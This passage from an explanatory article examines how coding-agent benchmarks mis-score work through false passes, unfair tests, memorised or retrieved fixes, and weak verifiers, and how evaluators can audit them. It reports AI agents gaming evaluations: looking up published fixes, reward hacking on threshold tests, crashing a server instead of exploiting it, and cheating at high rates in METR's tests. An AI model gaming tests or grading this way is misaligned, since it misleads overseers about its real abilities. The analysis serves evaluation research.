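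The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the adjusted gap would be about 17 to 30 points, so the maintainers would be stricter than the tests at either end.

Only some of the rejected patches were false passes, meaning that they passed the tests but didn't resolve the issue, had bugs or broke other code. Maintainers rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, and those patches may still have met every requirement of the SWE-bench task. The 24.2 points cover both kinds of rejection, so they overstate how much false passes raised the scores.

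The balance between the two kinds changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more basic faults in patches that had passed. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed now passed the tests and drew complaints only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

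METR also asked how far each patch had got towards one the maintainer would merge. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. When METR used that lower bar for the agents, their adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so fussiness over final details doesn't explain the gap.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. Better prompts might also fix many of the complaints about quality. The study covers one harness and three projects, and its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some maintainers may have recognised the human patches, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the gap.

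Merge rates also improved more slowly than test scores, with a difference of 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). METR treats this as only suggestive. When the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 benchmark tasks that the company's o3 model didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

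In 49 of the 82, the tests required a particular implementation. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, read type hints when it draws diagrams. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote and which is not mentioned in the issue. A patch that solves the problem but names the function differently fails before any test runs.

In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the original change to sympy's `nthroot_mod` function fixed three issues. The agent receives only one of them, but the tests check all three. The remaining seven tasks had other flaws.

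These 82 tasks are about 16% of the full benchmark. The true share of flawed tasks could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes as "a selected subset of difficult Verified tasks".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, with five engineers on each flagged task, found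 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had cleared.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't specify.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Misleading prompts contradict the tests or point the agent towards the wrong behaviour.
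- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Low coverage causes false passes, and the other three problems cause false fails. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the Open Library project that calls for one space where the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review chose in 4.1%.

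The benchmark's makers have since reached similar numbers. Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, but many of the repairs only tidied the files that run the tests. In 156 tasks, or 21%, the main defect was a requirement that the instruction didn't state or a contradiction between the instruction and the tests. In another 34, or 5%, the main defect was weak tests. OpenAI's agent-assisted review found 23% of tasks broken in ways that hurt honest agents, not counting low coverage.

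### Why the audits disagree

Estimates of the share of unfair tasks on Verified range from 5% to 23%. In 2025, Brand and Denain reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives 6% of the benchmark. Including tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved raises the figure to 10%, so they estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%.

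METR found fewer problems. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches across 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Aggarwal and Hu examined every task in Verified and Pro. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and new tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task as unfair only if both models answered no. On tasks already known to be fair or unfair, none of which they had used to develop the prompt, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro.

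| Audit | Tasks examined | Judged flawed | Share of whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 that the top five systems failed | 14 (35%) | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| METR, Verified | 27 with a failed patch | 1 (4%) | not estimated |
| OpenAI, Verified | 138 that o3 often failed | 82 (59.4%) | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Verified | all 500 | 117 | 23% |
| OpenAI, Pro, agent-assisted | 286 flagged by a filter | 200 | 27.4%, including weak tests |
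| OpenAI, Pro, engineers | the same 286 | 249 | 34.1%, including weak tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu, Pro | all 731 | 258 | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, Pro | all 731 | 156 | 21%, excluding weak tests |

The choice of tasks explains much of the variation in the percentages. Unfair tasks are more common among those that agents fail, because better programming doesn't help an agent pass them. Aggarwal and Hu flagged only 5% of the Verified tasks that at least nine in ten of the top 30 submissions had solved, but 85% of those that none had solved. An audit of hard tasks will therefore find a high share of unfair ones, and that share will rise as agents improve and solve more of the fair ones.

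METR's rate is low partly because its patches came from older models, which still failed many fair tasks. METR also used a different standard, under which a maintainer could refuse to merge a patch that worked. The sample was small too, and one task out of 27 is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 18%.

Reviewers also disagree about what is unfair. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks had been flawed, as in Brand and Denain's sample, the total would have been 48 tasks, or about 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's figure of 16% is therefore higher because its reviewers judged a larger share of the hard tasks to be flawed, not because there were more hard tasks. Brand and Denain found a lower rate even though they tried to be strict. They counted one task as invalid because its issue mentioned only negative hours while its tests also checked negative minutes, though many programmers would consider those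 tests fair.

Aggarwal and Hu's question is even stricter, because a task is flagged if one reasonable fix fails, even a fix that almost nobody would write. On the validation set, the models wrongly flagged four supposedly fair tasks, which nearly all the top submissions solved. The tests for those tasks did require one particular choice, such as the order of a list, but agents generally made it.

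### How many failed patches were right?

An unfair test lowers a score only if an agent writes a correct patch that fails it. To estimate how often this happens, Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests on flagged tasks and reran existing patches.

In one of these tasks, a date field in Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. As the issue is written, a patch only has to stop the crash, but the test also requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A patch that returns whatever the user submitted, as the field already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

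Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to accept other reasonable fixes. The new tests had to reject the original faulty code and accept both the human fix and the patches that had already passed. The model produced acceptable tests for 93 tasks. It classed the tests for another 15 as matching the description and left them unchanged. The researchers then ran the looser tests on 2,186 patches from the top 30 submissions. These patches had originally failed only the tests for new behaviour, and 61% of them passed the looser tests.

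Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither model had flagged. When they made Claude loosen one requirement in each, 29% of the failed patches passed, most of them from five tasks. In four of those five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The original tests had correctly rejected those patches, so some of the 61% must be wrong too.

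If all of the rescued patches were correct, the median top-30 submission would gain 45 of the 500 tasks, or 9 points. The researchers say this is an upper limit. Correcting for false passes, also measured on the top 30 submissions, would lower a score by up to 14 points. If both corrections applied in full, an agent that scores 78% would have a true success rate of about 73%. By the definitions in the previous section, the tests would then accept 88% of its correct patches and about half of its wrong ones.

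If only half of each correction is real, the true success rate is 76%, and the tests accept 94% of correct patches and 28% of wrong ones. Either way, the two errors mostly cancel in the overall score, but not for a user who receives one patch. A strong agent's wrong patches tend to be nearly correct, and the tests seem to accept a large share of them.

### How can agents score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

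According to OpenAI, the best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks rejected every honest solution, no honest agent could score above 70%. At least ten points of the 80.3% must therefore have come from tasks OpenAI judged broken. This minimum is 8 points if 27.4% of tasks are broken and 14 points if 34.1% are. If the model failed any sound tasks, it must have passed even more of the broken ones.

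Low-coverage tests account for some of these points, because they make a task easier. Without them, the share of broken tasks is 23% in the agent-assisted review and 25% in the engineers' review, which leaves at least 4 or 5 points to explain.

The most likely explanation for much of the remainder is that agents can still solve some broken tasks. An agent may choose the expected name because the project uses similar names elsewhere, or return the expected value because it is the obvious one. On Verified, the top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the others. An agent that solved every sound Pro task and a third of the broken ones would score 80%.

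The model that scored 80.3% probably failed some sound tasks, though. If it solved 95% of the sound tasks, it must have passed nearly half of the broken ones. That rate is high for lucky guesses, so the model may have remembered or looked up some of the fixes.

The audit could also be wrong about some tasks. Dan and colleagues had engineers check the 200 tasks that their automatic audits had flagged, and the engineers found no valid complaint about 45 of them. OpenAI's results don't suggest errors on that scale. Its engineers formed their own view before they saw the automatic analysis, and "not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks.

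Scores on the repaired benchmark support the idea that flaws in the tasks caused many of the remaining failures. On the 642 tasks that Dan and colleagues kept, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and 9 of the 11 systems scored above 90%. The agents had no internet access while they worked, so they couldn't have downloaded the answers.

But the repairs also made some tasks easier. In 119 tasks, the main change was to state something that the tests required. A second engineer who hadn't seen the original task checked the edited instructions by writing a solution that had to pass the hidden tests. The researchers found some of the faults by examining where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, so the repairs may have helped those models more than others. The 99.4% is therefore a poor guide to how many sound tasks the earlier model could solve.

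### Which benchmarks make which mistakes?

False passes are the main problem for short programming exercises such as HumanEval. The description gives the function's name and usually some examples, so a correct program is unlikely to fail because of an unstated detail. HumanEval has fewer than eight tests per problem on average, so a wrong program has a good chance of passing.

Benchmarks built from real software projects both reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones, because programmers wrote the tests to confirm one particular change. The tests often check details that only that change needed and miss mistakes that its author didn't make. Longer instructions don't necessarily solve this. SWE-bench Pro lists names and requirements that SWE-bench leaves out, but Aggarwal and Hu still flagged a larger share of tasks in Pro than in SWE-bench Verified.

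The program that runs the tests can also fail, even when the tests are good. Dan and colleagues found that on some small test files, one testing tool started up to 128 parallel processes and crashed without running anything. In another task, a test needed software that wasn't installed, so the tool skipped the test and the scoring program counted it as a failure. In 16 of the tasks they removed, the scoring program required a whole file of tests to pass, so an unrelated or unreliable test could make a correct patch fail. The opposite error also occurred when, on 47 tasks, the program that read the results assigned tests to the wrong file and lost some of the failures.

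On desktop and database tasks, comparing the final state with an expected one works well if only one final state is right, but it produces false fails if the designer overlooked an acceptable alternative. Dong and colleagues cite an audit of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in which about one in six failed runs was a false fail. For an agent that fails 20% of its tasks, correcting false fails at that rate would add about 3 points to its score. They also cite an audit that found flawed checks in seven of ten agent benchmarks. Checking the final state can also produce false passes, as in the unconfirmed τ-bench refund described earlier.

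Some tests measure a quantity and compare it with a threshold. Dong and colleagues counted 18 tasks with such tests among the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one, the agent has to speed up a slow database query, and it passes if the new query runs fast enough. This doesn't penalise unusual solutions, but a slow computer could push a good one over the time limit.

Work of very different quality can pass the same threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of these tasks with four models and made the tests print the quantity they measured. On a task about speeding up portfolio calculations, every run by the three best models passed. Claude Opus 5's median program was 10.9 times faster than the starting point, while the other two models' median programs were 1.3 times faster. Two runs by the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by reward hacking, and both stood out in the printed measurements.

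## Can an agent pass hidden tests without doing the task?

An agent can pass hidden tests without solving the problem. It may have learned the answer in training, found it during the run, or changed something that affects the scoring. In each case the attempt counts towards pass@1, but the pass is not evidence of the skill the benchmark was built to measure.

The submitted code is often correct when an agent uses either of the first two routes. A copy of the maintainers' fix resolves the issue as well as the original, so stronger tests won't detect the copying.

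The number of leaked answers is a poor guide to how much they raise a score. If an agent can solve a share s of the tasks unaided, and passes a share r of the others because it has the answer, then

score = s + (1 − s) × r

Suppose an agent can solve 70% of tasks unaided and has the leaked answers to a third of all tasks, easy and hard alike. It scores 80%. The leak adds only 10 points because the agent would have solved most of the leaked tasks anyway.

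### Answers in the training data

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because leading models could reproduce parts of the original fixes. To test this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. It gave GPT-5 the fix and the tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. A judge model rated how much new information each reply revealed. Each of the three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task ID.

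This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, but OpenAI published only selected examples and didn't estimate how much this affected scores. A questioner who knows the answer can also reveal it, although OpenAI checked the clearest cases for this. A model that recites a fix when questioned might not use it while working, or might have solved the task without it.

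OpenAI's evidence that results were affected is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of Django had introduced it. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of its score, though some of the passes may have been good guesses.

Wu, He and colleagues (*BenchChecker*, 2026) tried to estimate how much having seen the fixes affects a model's score by removing tasks whose fixes it had probably seen. They first tested whether the model could complete distinctive snippets of a project's code, since success would suggest that it had trained on the project. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. For most of the top ten submissions to SWE-bench Verified, this left 174 of the 500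 tasks. The top submission solved 78.8% of the full benchmark and 74.7% of the remaining tasks. The tenth submission's score fell from 70.4% to 62.1%.

Part of that drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder, not because of memory. Tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the results to the original mix of difficulty shrinks the top submission's drop from 4.1 points to 1.2, and the tenth's from 8.3 to 5.3. The true effect could be larger, since the method misses some fixes that a project later rewrote. Wu and colleagues also found that the relative drop shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for those from 2025.

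Another way to test for memorization is to disguise the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) renamed each project's files, classes and functions, reordered and rewrote code near the bug, and reworded the issue, without changing how the program behaves. Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points of pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. The model that lost the most attempted only the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leakage. Where the researchers tested the changes separately, renaming lowered scores the most.

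The disguise removes descriptive names and the benefit of knowing the codebase, as well as memorised answers. In the researchers' example, a class called `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, a much less descriptive name. A programmer who has used Django for years would also work more slowly in a renamed copy. On one Django task, an agent submitted the same patch in both versions but needed 37 actions in the original and 217 in the disguised copy, mostly because it had to navigate unfamiliar code.

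Chen and colleagues also applied the disguise to 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, to check that it didn't simply make tasks harder. GPT-5.4-mini, the only model they tested on these tasks, scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. The check is weak because the model solved only 19 tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been just four or five. Judging by both studies, familiarity with the projects adds points on SWE-bench Verified, but most of the score doesn't depend on it.

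Some developers now exclude tasks that their models may have memorised. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation and leaving the flagged tasks out of the headline scores, which makes those scores harder to compare with outside runs on the full set. *SWE Atlas* screened its own benchmark by measuring how closely passing solutions resembled the original solutions, and found little resemblance. But Wu and colleagues point out that a model can remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently.

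### Answers within reach during the run

An agent that hasn't memorised a fix may still find it, because benchmarks like SWE-bench consist of old bugs whose fixes are already public. Sometimes the task itself contains the answer. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and colleagues that found the solution in the issue's text or comments for about a third of successful patches. More often, the agent has to look for the answer on the public web or in a copy of the project's later history included with the task.

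In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how much this affects scores. Jain's company, Cursor, ran the same models on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, in both a standard environment and a sealed one. The sealed environment hid the project's history and blocked the internet except for downloads from approved software registries. The last column of the table gives r from the formula above, with the sealed score as s and on the assumption that access never turns a pass into a failure.

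| Benchmark and model | Standard | Sealed | Gap in points | Share of sealed failures that access turned into passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 | 52% |
| Pro, Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 | 45% |
| Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 51% |
| Multilingual, Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 27% |
| Multilingual, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 13% |
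| Multilingual, Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 1% |

Cursor sells a coding product that competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative to public ones, so it benefits if readers distrust public benchmark scores. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on Pro, and Jain says that Cursor therefore doesn't treat Composer's standard Pro score as reliable. Composer failed more tasks without retrieval than Opus 4.8 did, so there were more failures that retrieval could turn into passes. Its larger gap therefore doesn't mean that it used retrieval more effectively.

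Sealing the environment also changed the ranking. Jain lists 18 combinations of model and effort setting for Multilingual, and Composer 2.5 ranked ninth among them in the standard environment and last in the sealed one. Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Opus 4.6 Max fell from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between those two models came from access to the answers. Jain gives no error bars, and the gaps of 1 or 2 points that some models showed could be random variation between runs.

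Cursor also had an AI auditor read Opus 4.8 Max's attempts at the 731 Pro tasks without telling it which had passed. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts, about 400, had retrieved the fix. But the model solved only about 100 fewer tasks when the environment was sealed, so it could apparently have solved around three-quarters of those 400 without retrieving the fix.

While repairing SWE-bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the published fix word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, which lowered its score on the full benchmark by about 16 points. They also report results on SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate corrected version by Zheng and colleagues (2026). Blocking leakage there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into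 passes. If that comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23 points. The small number of new passes suggests that chance explains only a small part of the fall.

A sealed score can also be too high if the model remembers the fix, which sealing can't prevent, or too low if the agent needed web documentation that any programmer would consult. A copied fix passes the unfair tests in these benchmarks, but an honest solution may fail them, so some of the passes lost to sealing could have been on tasks that no agent could fairly pass.

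Some models look up answers less often than Opus 4.8 Max did. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their repaired benchmark, the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs. The repaired instructions state more of what the tests require, which may have given it less reason to look. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched past SWE-bench Verified runs and found retrieved solutions behind at least 0.1% of them. Jain's figures also depend on the prompt, since the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. Some of Cursor's copies of the tasks predated a correction by SWE-bench's maintainers that removed the later history, but by the auditor's count, Opus 4.8 used that history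 in only 9% of attempts and the public web in 57%.

Training may teach models to look for answers. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which reference solutions were accidentally accessible to the agent. On one set of coding tasks, the agent used them in 12.3% of all attempts and 42.8% of the attempts that earned a reward. Attempts that used an exposed solution were about five times as likely to earn a reward as those that didn't, so training would tend to reinforce this behavior. The developers removed the leaks they had identified.

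### Changing the score itself

An agent may also be able to affect the grading. SWE-bench Pro originally ran its hidden tests in the same container where the agent had worked, so a change outside the submitted patch could change the test results. Dan and colleagues now apply each patch to a fresh copy of the project, as SWE-bench does, and run the tests there. In a handful of runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an openly available model, the work passed in the agent's container but failed in the fresh copy.

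The agents in those runs had made imitations of software that they couldn't download because the network was closed. They may have wanted only to get their code running, but the effect on the score was the same as if they had meant to cheat. Closing the network had blocked one route to an undeserved pass but made another more attractive. A fresh copy doesn't catch an imitation inside the patch, so the researchers inspect the patches for imitations.

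An agent can also get a false pass by exploiting a weak check. On a cybersecurity benchmark that CAISI uses internally, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server. In at least 4.8% of runs they passed by crashing the server instead, according to Hamin and Edelman. Clean containers and closed networks don't prevent this. Even on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found wrong patches that pass the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. This shows that such passes are possible but doesn't measure how often agents submit them.

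### Three scores from the same runs

An evaluator who finds that an agent cheated has to decide how to count the attempt. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended. The score is equally misleading whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, though that understanding matters for other reasons.

An agent might attempt 100 tasks, solve 50, fail 20 and pass the other 30 by cheating. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator discards those 30 attempts, and 80% if they count as successes. Its success rate without cheating could be from 50% to 80%, depending on how many of the 30 tasks it could have solved properly.

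METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids.

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
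|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. The lowest assumes that the model would have failed every task on which it was caught cheating, and it still counts undetected cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model's limits, so the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. The highest estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. An evaluator needs to see a model fail to find the limit of its ability, and counting cheating as success removes many of those failures.

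METR instead relied on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the general trend in AI progress, which led it to think that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication under a confidentiality agreement. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that were based on nonpublic information.

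Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent does the task within the rules, which matters to anyone relying on it to follow them. Counting it as success measures how often the agent gets its result accepted by any means, which is useful for judging what an agent might manage despite restrictions. Discarding the attempts is meant to estimate what the agent would score if it never cheated, but this works only if it cheats no more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Rerunning those tasks with the route closed, as Cursor did, measures that score without relying on this assumption.

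### Is looking up a fix cheating?

At work, a programmer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug should normally use that fix, because writing a new one would waste time and might introduce a new fault. On this view, an agent that searches for an existing solution is showing good judgement, and a sealed test penalises it for doing so. Jain partly accepts this argument and says that broad access should be part of the task in some evaluations.

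The argument justifies open access, but it doesn't make the open score a good forecast. Every bug in these benchmarks has a published fix, while many of the bugs that a company wants fixed have none, particularly in its own private code. If a share q of a user's bugs have a fix that the agent could find, and the tasks are otherwise similar, the expected success rate is

q × open score + (1 − q) × sealed score

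For Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, this gives 74.4% if one in ten of a user's bugs has a published fix and 80.1% if half do. The open score of 87.1% applies only if all of them do.

The defence also doesn't cover an agent that was told not to look for the answer, or one that changes how its work is graded. Crashing a server doesn't help a client who asked whether a particular flaw could be exploited.

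## How can a hidden verifier be checked, and its score reported?

Evaluators can test a verifier by giving it work they know to be right or wrong and checking its verdicts. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for several agent benchmarks in *Veritas*. They needed official verdicts they could trust to evaluate their own system, which writes verifiers automatically.

### The reference solution and the empty submission

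One way to check a hidden verifier is to run it on the task's reference solution, which should pass. If it fails, the environment, the tests or the reference is faulty, and an agent's failure on that task is little evidence about the agent. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 22 failed. Another 10 gave no verdict, and one environment didn't build. The researchers blamed their own setup, not the benchmark, and excluded all 33 tasks. Without this check, they might have counted those tasks, half the benchmark, as failures for every agent.

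This check can't detect a test that is too strict, because the reference solution always passes a test that requires the function names it uses. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of reviving old software with coding agents, adds a stricter check, in which the researchers solve each case the way the specification tells the agent to and record the remaining error. If that error is larger than the test permits, an agent that follows the specification can't pass.

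In *Vero* (2026), agents write software and machine-checked proofs that it is correct. An agent can instead prove that the task is faulty because the reference breaks its own specification, no program can meet one of the requirements, or the requirements contradict each other.

A verifier should fail an empty submission. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer asks for something the airline forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, still gave full marks for doing nothing on 23 of the 146 tasks that Zhang and colleagues tested. Checking what the agent told the customer would distinguish a correct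 refusal from silence.

### Planting mistakes

A verifier that rejects an empty submission may still accept one that is only mostly complete. Evaluators can test for this by damaging a correct solution and submitting it, which software engineers call mutation testing. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions for the DeepSWE benchmark. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. On 33 τ²-bench tasks, the verifier rejected an empty run but accepted at least one run with a missing step or a slightly wrong value. On those tasks, it rejected only about half of the runs with such errors.

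Someone has to confirm that each planted mistake is a mistake. Terminal-Bench's tests accepted 44 of 133 altered solutions, but a manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement. Some of the alterations had removed only a printed message.

Evaluators should test a verifier on runs with extra actions as well as runs with omissions. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct runs on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which uses business software. Neither verifier passed a run with missing or incorrect work. But in an AppWorld task where the agent must request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner, the tests passed a run that sent one request twice. WorkArena's verifier, when called once after the form was submitted, passed all 36 valid test runs that filled in a field the task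 hadn't mentioned.

Abrich fixed the AppWorld tests for two kinds of task by adding a count of the new records. The new tests rejected all six runs with duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests, though 12 of those made the same changes as the reference.

Planted mistakes can reveal only the gaps someone thought to look for. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results don't show how often real agents benefit from these gaps. Sending the same payment request twice is a realistic mistake, since 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline results did so.

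A language model can suggest gaps, but its suggestions also need testing. Zhang and colleagues had one read the scoring code for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. It reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute these, and 158 remained. The researchers ran test cases for 70 of those, confirming 36 and refuting 2. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks. One confirmed fault gave full marks to a program that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

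### Correct work that looks different

Submitting correct solutions that differ from the reference can expose false fails, but small differences make this a weak test. For example, Zhang and colleagues copied the reference solutions to τ²-bench tasks and added a harmless step, such as looking up a record, and no run failed because of the added step.

They also found that the language model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks, rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. It is supposed to allow numerical errors of up to 5%, but it rejected values that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted values that were 6% off on 40. On 72 tasks, it changed its verdict when given the same input twice.

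Independent solutions test a verifier better than edited copies do. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends investigating the verifier whenever several separately written programs agree with each other but not with the expected answer. This check can still miss an unfair test if all the programs satisfy it. The programs may also agree because they share a misreading of the specification, which is likely if one model wrote them all.

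### Is every requirement stated?

If a program asks a server to delete a record that doesn't exist, the server can reasonably return code 404, meaning "not found", or 204, meaning the request succeeded. A test that accepts only one of these codes is unfair unless the specification requires that code.

Guo and colleagues built a review step into BackendForge to keep out such tests. They began with 7,250 tests and a reference server that a coding agent had written, then had another agent look for missing tests. Each proposed test went through the following steps:

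1. The researchers ran the test on the current reference server. If the server passed, they discarded the test.
2. If the server failed, a review agent looked for support for the test in the written specification and the formal list of requests. It rejected tests that relied on undocumented behaviour or an arbitrary choice of code.
3. If the test was supported, the coding agent repaired the reference server. It couldn't change the specification or the test.
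4. The test joined the benchmark only if the repaired server passed it and every test accepted earlier.

The review agent rejected 113 tests, and 640 were added to the benchmark. These 640 increased the number of tests by only 9% but lowered GPT-5.5's score from 55.4% to 28.6% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 58.9% to 17.9%, putting GPT-5.5 ahead. A server must pass every test for its task, so a few new tests can change many results.

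For the same reason, a few mistakes by the review agent could matter. If 2% of the 640 new tests were unfair, those tests (about 13) could affect up to 13 of the 56 tasks. Step 1 also discards any test that the reference already passes, even if that test would have caught a mistake that other agents make.

### Stricter tests can add false fails

A lower score after such a revision doesn't prove that the new tests are more accurate. Suppose the old tests accept 98% of correct work and 30% of wrong work, while the stricter tests accept 85% and 5%. The table applies the earlier formula for a verifier's errors to these rates.

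| True success rate | Score on old tests | Score on stricter tests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 45% |
| 90% | 91% | 77% |

The stricter tests are more accurate for the weaker agent but much less accurate for the stronger one. An evaluator who measured only false passes would prefer the stricter tests for both agents.

Tests written by language models seem especially likely to be too strict. On 33 Terminal-Bench tasks, verifiers generated by Zhang and colleagues' system rejected 97% of empty submissions but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official verifiers they audited were more often too lenient, accepting wrong work.

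Reducing false passes doesn't always increase false fails. Abrich's request count caught duplicates without rejecting any known correct run, because the task determined how many requests to send. Tests risk failing correct runs when they require a specific choice that the task left open.

### Reviewing a random sample

All the checks so far use submissions that the evaluator built or chose. To learn how often the verifier misjudges a particular agent, people have to review a random sample of that agent's attempts, preferably without seeing the verdicts. The sample must include both passes and failures. The true success rate is then approximately

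score × share of sampled passes that are correct + (1 − score) × share of sampled failures that are correct

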